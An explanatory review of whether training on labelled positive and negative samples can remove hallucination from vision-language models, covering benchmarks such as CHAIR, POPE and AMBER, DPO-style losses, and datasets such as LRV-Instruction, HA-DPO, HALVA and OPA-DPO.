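# Can hallucination in vision-language models be trained away with large labelled positive and negative sample sets?

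## What visual hallucination is and how labelled samples are used against it

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, ask questions about charts and documents, and get descriptions of pictures they cannot see. Sometimes a model makes a statement about an image that the image does not support, such as mentioning a bench that isn't there or getting a colour wrong. Researchers call this hallucination. Text-only language models hallucinate too, but their hallucinations are usually false claims about the world, which can take some effort to check. A reader can check a claim about an image by looking at the image.

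One proposed remedy is to train the model on many labelled samples. A positive sample gives an answer that is faithful to the image. A negative sample contains, or asks about, something the image does not show, and is labelled as such. How much this could reduce hallucination depends a good deal on how training uses the labels and which part of the model it changes.

### The model and its mistakes

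Most open vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connector converts those numbers into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then takes the converted image and the user's words as one sequence and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical example, LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that is still widely used in hallucination research. LLaVA-1.5's encoder is a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and its language model is Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

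Developers usually train the vision encoder and the language model separately and join them afterwards. Bai, Wang and colleagues' survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes two stages of training for joining them. First, developers freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the connector, on pairs of images and captions from the web. Then they train on examples containing an image, an instruction and a response, often updating the language model as well. Training on labelled samples to reduce hallucination normally comes after both stages. Training changes only the unfrozen parts, and in the original LLaVA the vision encoder stayed frozen through both stages.

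In their survey, Bai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error, which a photograph of a kitchen can illustrate. A woman in a green apron cuts bread at a table, a cat sits under a chair, and a refrigerator stands against the wall. There is no microwave. A description that mentions a microwave contains an object error. One that makes the apron red contains an attribute error, a category where the survey also puts wrong counts. One that has the cat sitting on the table contains a relation error, although both the cat and the table are real. Leaving the cat out is an omission, which is a different fault.

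Models can also make errors when a user's question assumes something that contradicts the image. *HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) calls this a question with a false premise, and the right response is to point out the false assumption. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example, in which the photograph shows a parked motorcycle with nobody on it and the question asks for the rider's gender. The original LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with better fine-tuning data answered that the rider was a man.

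### What a labelled sample looks like

The easiest labelled sample to produce is a yes/no question about an object. For the kitchen photograph, a negative sample would pair "Is there a microwave in the image?" with "No", and a positive one would pair the same question about the refrigerator with "Yes". Once the objects in a set of images have been listed, a script can produce these questions in bulk. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, and takes two "yes" and two "no" questions from each image, about 160,000 in all. The "no" questions fill a gap in ordinary training data. Bai and colleagues point out that such data consists mostly of conversations about things that are in the picture, and that models trained on it tend to answer "yes" to whatever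 they are asked.

A preference pair holds two answers to the same image and prompt, labelled only by which is better. For the prompt "Describe this image", the better answer might be "A woman in a green apron cuts bread at a table, with a refrigerator behind her", and the worse one might add a microwave that isn't in the image. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons from crowdworkers for about $3,000, with instructions to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only in a tie. Lim and colleagues instead had the model being trained write both answers. It described an image, other models checked the description, and it then rewrote the description to remove errors and add missing detail. Samples written by the model being trained are called on-policy.

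The most detailed form is a caption with its wrong phrase tagged, as in "A woman in a green apron cuts bread at a table, with a refrigerator and [hallucinated: a microwave] behind her." The tag marks which words are wrong, whereas with a preference pair this has to be inferred during training. Tags also take more work to make, because a person or model has to judge every phrase. To check a description, Lim and colleagues break it into objects, attributes and relations, have two separate models judge each item, and accept a label only where the two agree. They used the labels to guide the rewriting, and trained on the pairs.

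### What training does with the samples

In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to reproduce a given answer. Training adjusts the model so as to reduce a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model gives the desired answer more probability. For one sample the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln \pi_\theta(y_k \mid v, x, y_{<k})$$

Here $v$ is the image, $x$ is the prompt, and $y$ is the given answer of $n$ tokens, where $y_k$ is the $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ are the tokens before it. The model assigns the probability $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable numbers, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the sum is the answer's log-probability with the sign reversed. Training averages the loss over all the samples.

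If the answer to the microwave question, "No", is a single token, the loss is 1.61 when the model gives it a probability of 0.2 and 0.11 when the probability is 0.9. Probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of "No" lowers the combined probability of the alternatives, including "Yes".

Supervised fine-tuning works less well with preference pairs because it uses only the better answer, not the hallucinated one. Sun and colleagues used an automatic scorer to filter LLaVA's training data, fine-tuned a 2023 LLaVA model on what was left, and saw almost no change on two hallucination benchmarks. One possible explanation they offered was that the model doesn't learn from such training which of its own outputs are wrong, though they also thought the scorer might have been too weak.

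Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses both answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it for text-only models from two assumptions. One is that every answer has some hidden score, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. The other is that the ideal model earns the highest score it can while paying a penalty for drifting away from a fixed starting model. For that ideal model, an answer's score turns out to equal a constant times the log of how much more probable the answer has become since the start, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When one subtracts one score from the other, the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss on the model itself, with no need to train a separate scorer. With an image as part of the input, the loss for one pair is

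$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\ln \sigma\left( \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid v, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid v, x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid v, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid v, x)} \right)$$

where $y^+$ is the faithful answer and $y^-$ the hallucinated one. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this round of training. $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the method holds the model to that copy. $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. As before, training averages over all the pairs.

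Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0) = \ln 2$, or 0.693. If training then raises the faithful answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the hallucinated one's by 3, the difference is 5, which multiplied by $\beta$ gives 0.5, and the loss drops to $-\ln \sigma(0.5)$, or 0.474. The loss depends only on this difference, so it would also be 0.474 if training lowered the faithful answer's log-probability by 1 and the hallucinated one's by 6.

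| | Faithful answer, change in log-probability | Hallucinated answer, change in log-probability | Loss | Probability of the faithful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | unchanged |
| Faithful up, hallucinated down | +2 | −3 | 0.474 | 7.4 times as high |
| Both down | −1 | −6 | 0.474 | 0.37 times as high |

The loss can fall by the same amount whether the model becomes more or less likely to give the faithful answer. In practice the faithful answer does sometimes become less likely, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as a defect that needs a modified loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces the imbalance to the shape of the logarithm, which makes the loss fall more when the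 worse answer's probability is pushed towards zero than when the better answer's is raised.

If both answers lose probability, some third answer gains it, and the loss has no term for whether that answer is true. In one of Razin and colleagues' experiments, training a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose. The experiments used text-only models, each trained on a single prompt, so they show that this can happen but give little evidence of how often it gets this bad with images. Still, the same work found that displacement gets worse as the two answers get more alike, which is a little worrying for hallucination pairs that differ by one phrase. The loss also does nothing to make the model use the image $v$, and the model can end up ignoring it during preference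 training.

### How researchers count hallucinations

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, the oldest measure still in wide use. CHAIR-I is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, and CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. Coverage, which some papers call recall, is the share of objects in the image that the description mentions.

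Suppose a model describes the kitchen like this: "A woman in a green apron cuts bread with a knife at a table. A bowl stands beside her, a cat sits under a chair, and behind her are a refrigerator and a microwave." The caption mentions eight of COCO's kinds of object: woman, knife, table, bowl, cat, chair, refrigerator and microwave. One of them is absent from the photograph, so CHAIR-I is 1/8, or 12.5%. Because the caption contains an error, CHAIR-S is 100% for this caption alone, but it would be 1% for a batch that also included 99 clean captions. If the photograph contains 14 kinds of object, the caption correctly mentions seven of them, so coverage is 50%. "A woman at a table" would score 0% on both versions of CHAIR, the best possible result, but its coverage would be only 14%, so a CHAIR figure can mislead when coverage isn't reported with it.

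CHAIR has other limits. Calling the apron red would not change the score, because CHAIR counts only objects, and the original version counts only COCO's 80 kinds. It also depends on complete labels. Rohrbach and colleagues had to combine COCO's object labels with captions written by people, because either source alone made correct captions look hallucinated. The score also varies with the prompt. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports a CHAIR-S of 32.7% for the first LLaVA when asked for "a short caption", and 62.7% when asked for "a brief description", which produced longer text. Comparing CHAIR scores across papers therefore tells us little unless the settings match, so recent papers state theirs. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for instance, asks for a detailed description and caps it at 512 tokens.

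Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a steadier alternative. It consists of yes/no questions about objects, half of them absent from the image. The absent objects are chosen in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the image. The третий method produces the adversarial subset, which might include a question about a microwave in a kitchen that has a refrigerator but no microwave. The subsets reflect patterns in the errors. In the 2023 models that Li and colleagues examined, roughly half of all hallucinated objects were among the ten most common objects in COCO. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses all three subsets.

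Many papers, including *Generate, but Verify* (2025), report POPE results as F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of objects present that get a "yes"). A model that answers "yes" to everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67, which is the baseline for comparison. The first LLaVA, which answered "yes" to 95% of the random questions, scored 0.69.

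*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a broader benchmark that tests each model in two ways on 1,004 annotated images. The model describes each image freely, and the description is scored by CHAIR, coverage and other measures. It also answers yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations. Precision and recall are computed for the "no" answers, so a model gets no credit for always answering "yes". The 2023 results also show why both versions of CHAIR are needed. OpenAI's GPT-4V hallucinated 4.6% of the objects it mentioned, against 5.5% for Alibaba's Qwen-VL, yet 30.7% of its descriptions contained an error, against 23.6%. GPT-4V covered far more of each image (67% against 49%), and each extra object it mentioned was another opportunity for error.

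The remaining benchmarks test more than whether a model can list the objects in an image. MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open questions of eight types, including counting, spatial relations and objects that are not there. GPT-4 grades the answers against a human-written reference, and Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well. HallusionBench, by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), has 1,129 yes/no questions on 346 images. Experts edited 181 of these images so that the right answer to a question changes. The strictest score gives credit only when the model is right on every version of the image, so a model that answers from memory fails. GPT-4V scored 31% on this measure in 2023.

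HaloQuest has 7,748 questions that contain false premises, ask about hard visual details, or can't be answered because the image shows too little. It reserves 608 for testing and offers the rest as training data. Its 2024 results give reason for caution about generalising from small models. Human graders found that a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA answered 11% of the test questions correctly, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 76% of a subset without images of people.

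### What "trained away" could mean

In the weakest sense, training hallucination away means only lowering its rate, and labelled samples can clearly do that. Lim and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on 5,200 preference pairs and reduced CHAIR-S, the share of captions that name an object not in the image, from 51.4% to 12.2%, though the captions became somewhat less detailed.

A stricter reading of "trained away" is that errors become so rare that users can stop checking. How rare that is depends on the use. One wrong caption in a thousand is probably fine for sorting holiday photographs, but probably not for reading medical scans. Existing benchmarks are too small to show such a low rate. When a model makes no errors on a test of $n$ questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence. A perfect score would be compatible with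 an error rate of up to about 3% on MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions, and about 0.5% on HaloQuest, which has 608. Applying these figures to a user's images and questions assumes that they resemble the benchmark's.

In the strictest sense, hallucination has been trained away only if the model never makes an unsupported statement about any image, whatever the question. Testing can refute a claim that this has been achieved but cannot prove it, so the case for it would have to rest on an argument about how the models work. The claim must also require that the model still gives useful answers, because a model that answers "I cannot tell" to every question never hallucinates.

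## The case that enough labelled samples would remove it

Whether training can remove hallucination completely depends on what causes it. The simplest explanation is a gap in early training data, the same one that taught models to answer "yes" to whatever the user asked. On this view, the data taught models what is in an image but not what is absent from it, and developers can add the missing examples.

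Guo, Lan and colleagues (2024) state this view most strongly, in *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models*. The 2026 revision of their survey recommends adding explicit negative samples, labelling images in finer detail, and filtering out web data that might cause hallucination. They write that this strategy "fundamentally suppresses hallucinations at the root of the learning process". The sentence appears in a section on future directions and cites no experiment. Elsewhere, the survey lists causes that more data may not fix, such as the gap between how a model represents images and how it represents text. Most researchers who build these datasets write only of "mitigating" hallucination, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, describe the goal of their training as "eliminating model hallucinations".

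### Why missing negatives could be the cause

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found no hard negative samples in the data used to train five open models, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4.

A little arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose that "yes" is the right answer to a share $q$ of the training questions about objects, and that a model ignores the image. The best it can do is to give "yes" a probability of $q$ every time, which makes its average loss in supervised fine-tuning

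$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{blind}}(q) = -q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

The blind loss is the lowest loss a model can reach by knowing only the share of "yes" answers. If every answer is "yes", it is zero, and using the image cannot lower it. It is 0.20 when 95% of answers are "yes" and 0.69 at an even split. Training can reduce this loss only if the model learns a cue that distinguishes objects that are present from those that are absent.

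A model can learn to tell positive samples from negative ones without using the image. General knowledge is enough to answer negative questions about zebras in kitchens, but mostly not enough for questions about microwaves in kitchens. The argument therefore depends on negative samples that are plausible, and varied enough that no guess based on the text works for long. Its strongest form is that, with a large enough set of such samples, the model could reduce the loss only by using the image.

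The data can also teach errors directly. Liu and colleagues note that LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 were trained partly on text written by other models, which tends to be long and to mention things the image doesn't show. When two objects often appear together in the data, a model can also learn to report both when only one is present. Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment*, show LLaVA-1.5 reporting a toothpick in a photograph of only a knife, a spoon and a fork, and wrongly agreeing that a picture of a wedding cake contains a tie. These are faults in the data, so better data could in principle correct them. Learning theory also gives the idea some support, since a theorem shows that negative examples make possible some learning that positive examples alone do not.

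### The founding datasets

Liu and colleagues built the first large dataset of this kind, LRV-Instruction, which has 400,000 questions and commands covering 16 tasks. GPT-4 wrote them from text alone, so for most images Liu and colleagues gave it the descriptions in Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with captions for about 21 regions of each image.

The negative samples come in three levels. Some mention an object that isn't there, such as a microwave in the kitchen photograph. Others describe a real object incorrectly, such as calling a woman's green apron red. The rest change a fact in a caption, such as a name or a date. Ten annotators checked 500 samples and found 85% of the answers acceptable, so the training data still contains a fair amount of error.

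Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, two open models from 2023. On MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions, mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 55% to 78% on negative questions and from 62% to 69% on positive ones. Simply answering "no" more often would have lowered accuracy on positive questions, so the model learned something more than that. They attribute the gain on positive questions to the wider range of tasks in their data.

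mPLUG-Owl improved less on wrong attributes than on absent objects. GPT-4 graded the accuracy of the model's answers to negative questions out of 10, and the average rose from 4.2 to 8.9 for absent objects but only from 2.5 to 6.5 for real objects with wrong attributes. Checking an attribute takes a closer look at the image, and Liu and colleagues concluded that future models would need a more powerful vision encoder. Their samples could not improve the encoder because they had kept it frozen during training.

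Liu and colleagues also varied the ratio of positive to negative samples and tested the resulting models on yes/no questions. Accuracy on negative questions rose with the share of negative samples, which they took as confirmation that hallucination was "due to the lack of negative instructions". Accuracy on positive questions fell, from 95% with two positives for each negative to 92% with equal numbers, 87% with two negatives for each positive, and 10% with negatives alone. They judged the even split best. The model trained only on negatives was answering "no" to nearly every question, so the test also shows how readily the mix of answers in the training data shapes a model's tendency to say "yes" or "no".

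LRV-Instruction mostly trains a model to handle questions that contain something false. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) addresses errors that the model itself introduces in long descriptions. Its dataset, M-HalDetect, contains 16,000 descriptions of 4,000 COCO photographs, all written by InstructBLIP, an open model from 2023. Ten annotators marked parts of sentences as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", meaning subjective comment such as a remark that a street is bustling.

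With labels on parts of an answer, training doesn't need preference pairs. Gunjal and colleagues changed the DPO loss so that each labelled segment $s$ has a term of its own:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \begin{cases} -\ln \sigma(\beta r) & \text{if } s \text{ is accurate} \\ -\ln \sigma(-\beta r) & \text{if } s \text{ is inaccurate} \end{cases} \qquad r = \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid \cdot)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid \cdot)}$$

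The dot stands for everything that comes before the segment, including the image. This form avoids part of the trouble with ordinary DPO. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the value Gunjal and colleagues used, the two loss terms add up to 0.51 if training raises the log-probability of an accurate segment by 2 and lowers that of an inaccurate one by 3. They add up to 1.02 if training lowers the accurate segment's log-probability by 1 and the inaccurate one's by 6. Ordinary DPO would give both cases the same loss, because the difference between the two changes is 5 in each.

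On 50 new images, human graders found that training on the labels raised the accurate share of InstructBLIP's descriptions from 71% to 83%, which cuts the hallucinated share by 41%. Using the labels to train a model that picked the best of 64 descriptions did slightly better, with 87% of the content accurate. Gunjal and colleagues noticed that the descriptions became a little more generic after training. When they also treated analysis, such as subjective remarks, as an error, the benefit disappeared. They guessed that InstructBLIP usually ends on a subjective remark, and that a model discouraged from making one keeps adding description after it has no more accurate details to give.

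Zhao and colleagues used preference pairs in their method, HA-DPO. A vision-language model described 2,000 Visual Genome images, and GPT-4 checked each description against the image's annotations and corrected the errors. At first, the corrected answers also sounded more like GPT-4 than the originals did, so the model could learn the difference in style instead of the difference in accuracy. In one run it ended up repeating the same word or sentence. Zhao and colleagues then had GPT-4 rewrite both answers in each pair. Several rewrites of each description, plus further pairs in question-and-answer form, gave them about 16,000 pairs. MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE's random questions rose from 51.13% to 86.13%, still one of the largest gains reported from so few samples.

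In December 2023 Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucination Augmented Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Large Language Model*, brought in negative samples at an earlier point, the stage at which developers train the connector. GPT-4 altered true captions, for instance by turning a white bus into a red one with polka dots. The language model then condensed the image and each caption into a vector (a list of numbers), and training pulled the image's vector $v$ towards that of its true caption $t^+$ and away from the others:

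$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\ln \frac{f(v, t^+)}{f(v, t^+) + f(v, t^-) + \sum_k f(v, t_k)}$$

Here $f$ is larger the closer two vectors are, $t^-$ is the altered caption, and the $t_k$ are captions of other images.

Jiang and colleagues also trained without the altered captions, which isolates the effect of these negative samples. LLaVA's average F1 on POPE rose from 66.5 to 69.2 without them and to 78.3 with them, which is good evidence that false captions add something that true ones don't. For LLaVA-1.5, a better model to start with, the corresponding scores were 86.2, 86.3 and 87.3. The experiment also shows that a large number of samples can achieve little. MiniGPT-4 had altered captions for about 10 million images, but its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench's open questions fell only from 71% to 65%. Training at this stage changed only the connector. With the two LLaVA models,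 also training the vision encoder made little difference, and also training the language model made the results much worse, cutting the first LLaVA's POPE score from 78.3 to 63.4.

Sarkar and colleagues published the last of these founding datasets in 2024, and presented the work at a conference in 2025. The dataset has 21,500 pairs, and HALVA is their name for the models they trained on it. Google's Gemini wrote correct answers with the help of Visual Genome's annotations, and Sarkar and colleagues then swapped individual phrases for false ones, so that "white shirt" might become "black dress". Many of the false phrases name things that often occur with the true ones. Their loss covers only the swapped phrases:

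$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{phrase}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{p_i^+}{p_i^+ + p_i^-}$$

where $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ are the probabilities of the $i$-th correct phrase and its false replacement, and $N$ is the number of replacements. If the correct phrase has a probability of 0.2 and the false one 0.3, the loss is 0.92. If the false one drops to 0.05, the loss is 0.22. Only the ratio counts, so Sarkar and colleagues added a second term that penalises the model for drifting from its original predictions.

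Nothing in this work suggests that samples will run out. Liu and colleagues replaced Visual Genome's human captions with ones from a captioning model. On GQA, a general question-answering benchmark, mPLUG-Owl scored 41% before this training, 64% after training on samples based on the human captions, and 60% with the machine-made ones. Negative samples are also easy to produce in bulk. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) describes POVID, a method that, among other things, distorts an image until the model hallucinates and uses the hallucinated answer as the negative sample.

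### What a jump on yes/no questions means

After training, MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE's random questions rose from 51% to 86%, and its share of "yes" answers fell from 98.66% to 42.20%. Half of the questions were about absent objects, so the gain may partly reflect a weaker tendency to answer "yes" rather than better perception. The percentages Zhao and colleagues report are detailed enough to work out the underlying counts.

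| Model (2023) | "Yes" rate | Accuracy | "Yes" to an absent object (of 1,500) | "No" to a present object (of 1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 before HA-DPO | 98.7% | 51.1% | 1,463 | 3 |
| MiniGPT-4 after | 42.2% | 86.1% | 91 | 325 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B before HA-DPO | 51.1% | 89.6% | 172 | 140 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B after | 47.1% | 90.5% | 99 | 185 |

We can think of a model as answering "yes" when the evidence for an object passes some threshold. If the threshold is very low, the model says "yes" to almost everything, and its accuracy is close to 50% however good the evidence is. Raising the threshold can then improve accuracy a great deal without changing what the model gets from the image. MiniGPT-4's answers before training hint at this. It said "no" only 40 times in 3,000 questions, but 37 of those answers were right, so it could already recognise that at least some objects were absent.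 Forty answers are too few to show how many more absences it could have recognised, and some of the gain from training may well be real learning.

Better visual recognition should reduce both false claims and missed objects, while a higher threshold for answering "yes" reduces false claims but increases missed objects. Both models in the table changed in the second way. MiniGPT-4 invented far fewer objects but began to miss real ones. LLaVA-1.5, which had no strong "yes" bias to correct, made 73 fewer false claims and missed 45 more real objects, for a net gain of 28 correct answers in 3,000. Jiang and colleagues' results for the first LLaVA follow the same pattern. On the random questions, its accuracy rose from 51% to 82% as its "yes" rate fell from 99.9% to 45.2%, but the share of real objects it recognised fell from 99% to 77%.

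Correcting the bias is still useful, because saying "yes" to an absent object is a hallucination and people do ask models yes/no questions. But the jump shouldn't be read as a measure of hallucination in general. Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4 check every sentence of the models' detailed descriptions of 200 images. The share of sentences with a hallucination fell from 47.3% to 44.4% for MiniGPT-4 and from 36.7% to 34.0% for LLaVA-1.5. The researchers acknowledged that the problem "remains severe".

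Sarkar and colleagues tested the HALVA models on both parts of AMBER, the yes/no questions and the free descriptions. VILA-1.5 in the table is an open model from 2024.

| Model, before → after HALVA training | F1 on yes/no questions | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 74.7 → 83.4 | 36.4% → 32.2% | 51.0% → 53.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 73.1 → 86.5 | 30.5% → 30.4% | 51.9% → 52.6% |
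| VILA-1.5 13B | 82.2 → 87.9 | 56.1% → 54.2% | 63.3% → 63.9% |

The larger LLaVA-1.5 gained 13 points on the questions, but its descriptions contained errors as often as before. AMBER computes F1 on the "no" answers, so a model biased toward "yes" starts with a low score and can gain many points by losing that bias. The same model had this bias on HallusionBench, where Sarkar and colleagues report that its bias score (zero means none) fell from 0.38 to 0.20 with training. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 is better evidence for the optimistic view. Its descriptions improved too, and they covered slightly more of each image, which a higher threshold alone would not produce.

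### What should follow if the view is right

If hallucination comes from missing samples, the error rate should keep falling as developers add them. A rate that levelled off well above zero would count against this view, unless the added samples were too similar to the existing ones. Datasets have grown. *Hal-Eval* (2024) added 130,000 hallucination samples to LLaVA-1.5's training data, and the resulting model improved on hallucination benchmarks and on most general ones. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) released 150,000 samples with labels on individual tokens, though these were meant for training detectors. *Generate, but Verify* uses 1.3 million samples. Comparing the early datasets doesn't settle whether size helps, because they differ in almost everything else. On POPE's random questions, mPLUG-Owl reached 86% with LRV-Instruction's 400,000 samples, and MiniGPT-4 reached 86% with HA-DPO's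 16,000.

If a model has learned to check the image, its descriptions should also stay at least as detailed, so coverage should hold steady or rise as errors fall. All three HALVA models meet this test, but the version of LLaVA-1.5 that Zhao and colleagues trained with HA-DPO does not. When Sarkar and colleagues ran it on AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination had fallen from 36.4% to 30.9%, but coverage had also fallen, from 51.0% to 49.8%. Jiang and colleagues suspected that LRV-Instruction would similarly reduce detail, because its answers are all under 30 words and a model trained on them may learn to be brief.

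Finally, training should also reduce kinds of error that the samples don't cover. If a model has learned the general rule of saying only what the image supports, then training it not to report microwaves that aren't there should also help it with misread charts and optical illusions. If it has learned only about microwaves and similar objects, every kind of error needs its own samples, and the number required could be more than anyone can collect. Sarkar and colleagues ran a small test of this with HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions very different from the phrase swaps in their training data. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points for the smaller LLaVA-1.5, 2.6 for the larger one and 1.2 for VILA-1.5, but both LLaVA models still got about half the questions wrong.

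## The case that the kind of sample matters more than the number

Sets of negative samples of similar size have had very different effects on the same model, which suggests that a shortage of such samples is not the only cause of hallucination. Many researchers now explain the difference by the kind of sample. They think a sample is useful when it contains a mistake that the model being trained makes, and when the model can't learn the right answer from it without using the image. On this view, a large general-purpose set is mostly wasted effort, and a few thousand well-chosen pairs can do more.

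*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested several published versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, each trained on a different set. In one of the tests, Object HalBench, a model describes 300 photographs in detail. The score, a form of CHAIR-S, is the share of descriptions that mention at least one absent object. LLaVA-1.5 scored 56.5% before any of this training.

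| Method | Samples | Where the two answers came from | Descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALVA (2024) | 21,500 | A correct answer, and a copy with errors added | 49.1% |
| HA-DPO (2023) | 6,000 | The model's answer, and GPT-4's correction | 44.9% |
| POVID (2024) | 17,000 | A correct answer, and a copy with errors added | 35.9% |
| RLAIF-V (2024) | 74,800 | Both from the model itself | 9.9% |
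| OPA-DPO (2025) | 4,800 | The model's answer, and a correction the model had first learned to imitate | 6.1% |

(Zhao and colleagues' own count for HA-DPO is about 16,000.) The smallest set gave the lowest rate, so size alone doesn't explain the order. But the methods also differ in their images, prompts and losses, so the table can't show that the source of the answers made the difference.

### Whose mistakes the samples contain

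Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, sort these methods by who wrote the answers. For the kitchen photograph, one method is to add a microwave to a correct description. If LLaVA-1.5 would have invented a clock instead, training on this pair does little to prevent that. Another method is to have GPT-4 correct the model's own description, which includes the clock. The model did make this mistake, but the corrected answer is in GPT-4's words, so training can teach style instead of accuracy, as in early runs of HA-DPO. A third method is to have the model write both answers, which keeps the style the same, but both may contain hallucinations.

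Yang, Luo and colleagues also argue that DPO can hardly learn from an outsider's answer at all. DPO's derivation includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is the KL divergence between the two:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid v, x) \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid v, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v, x)}$$

The sum runs over all possible answers. If the starting model gives an answer almost no probability and the trained model gives it a noticeable probability, the fraction becomes enormous, and so does the penalty. The ideal model under this objective therefore almost never gives that answer, however good the answer is.

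Suppose the model's own hundred-token descriptions have a log-probability of about −90, and one that GPT-4 wrote from scratch has −200. With $\beta$ at 0.1, raising the log-probability of GPT-4's description by 50 during training cuts the loss from 0.693 to 0.007, even if the hallucinated answer's probability stays the same. The pair then has almost no further effect on training. But GPT-4's description is still at −150, so the model will almost never write anything like it.

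OPA-DPO, proposed by Yang, Luo and colleagues, makes the corrections more probable before DPO begins. LLaVA-1.5 writes answers, and GPT-4V scores each sentence for hallucination and corrects the errors with as few changes as it can. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the corrected answers and on reference answers from the dataset. DPO starts from this fine-tuned model, which is also the reference model in the loss. Models trained with OPA-DPO on 4,800 samples hallucinated less on AMBER and Object HalBench than those trained with the best earlier method on 16,000. Yang, Luo and colleagues also ran DPO on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with and without the preparatory step, using the same 4,800 samples, and the step improved the results significantly. This comparison is better evidence than one between different methods, although the step also gives the model an extra round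 of training on correct answers.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, found a cheaper way to label a model's own answers. They had DeepSeek-V3, a language model, mark 8,400 responses as hallucinated or not, and used the labels to train a classifier. LLaVA-1.5 then wrote five answers to each prompt. For each pair, they took the answer the classifier rated least likely to be hallucinated as the better one and the answer it rated most likely as the worse. They dropped any prompt where all five answers contained a hallucination, or none did. After an earlier round of training that used reference answers, they trained on about 6,400 of these pairs. On Object HalBench, the hallucination rate fell from 55.0% to 12.3% for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 and from 52.0% to 11.3% for the larger one.

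Yu and colleagues then tested whether the source of the better answers matters, using the plain DPO loss. They kept the prompts and the hallucinated answers, and replaced only the better answers with reference answers from the dataset. Of 300 descriptions by the smaller model, 41 mentioned an absent object after training with the model's own answers, and 73 did after training with the reference answers. The hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench's open questions were 34% and 48% respectively. Few experiments on this subject are as clean, because both versions used the same number of pairs.

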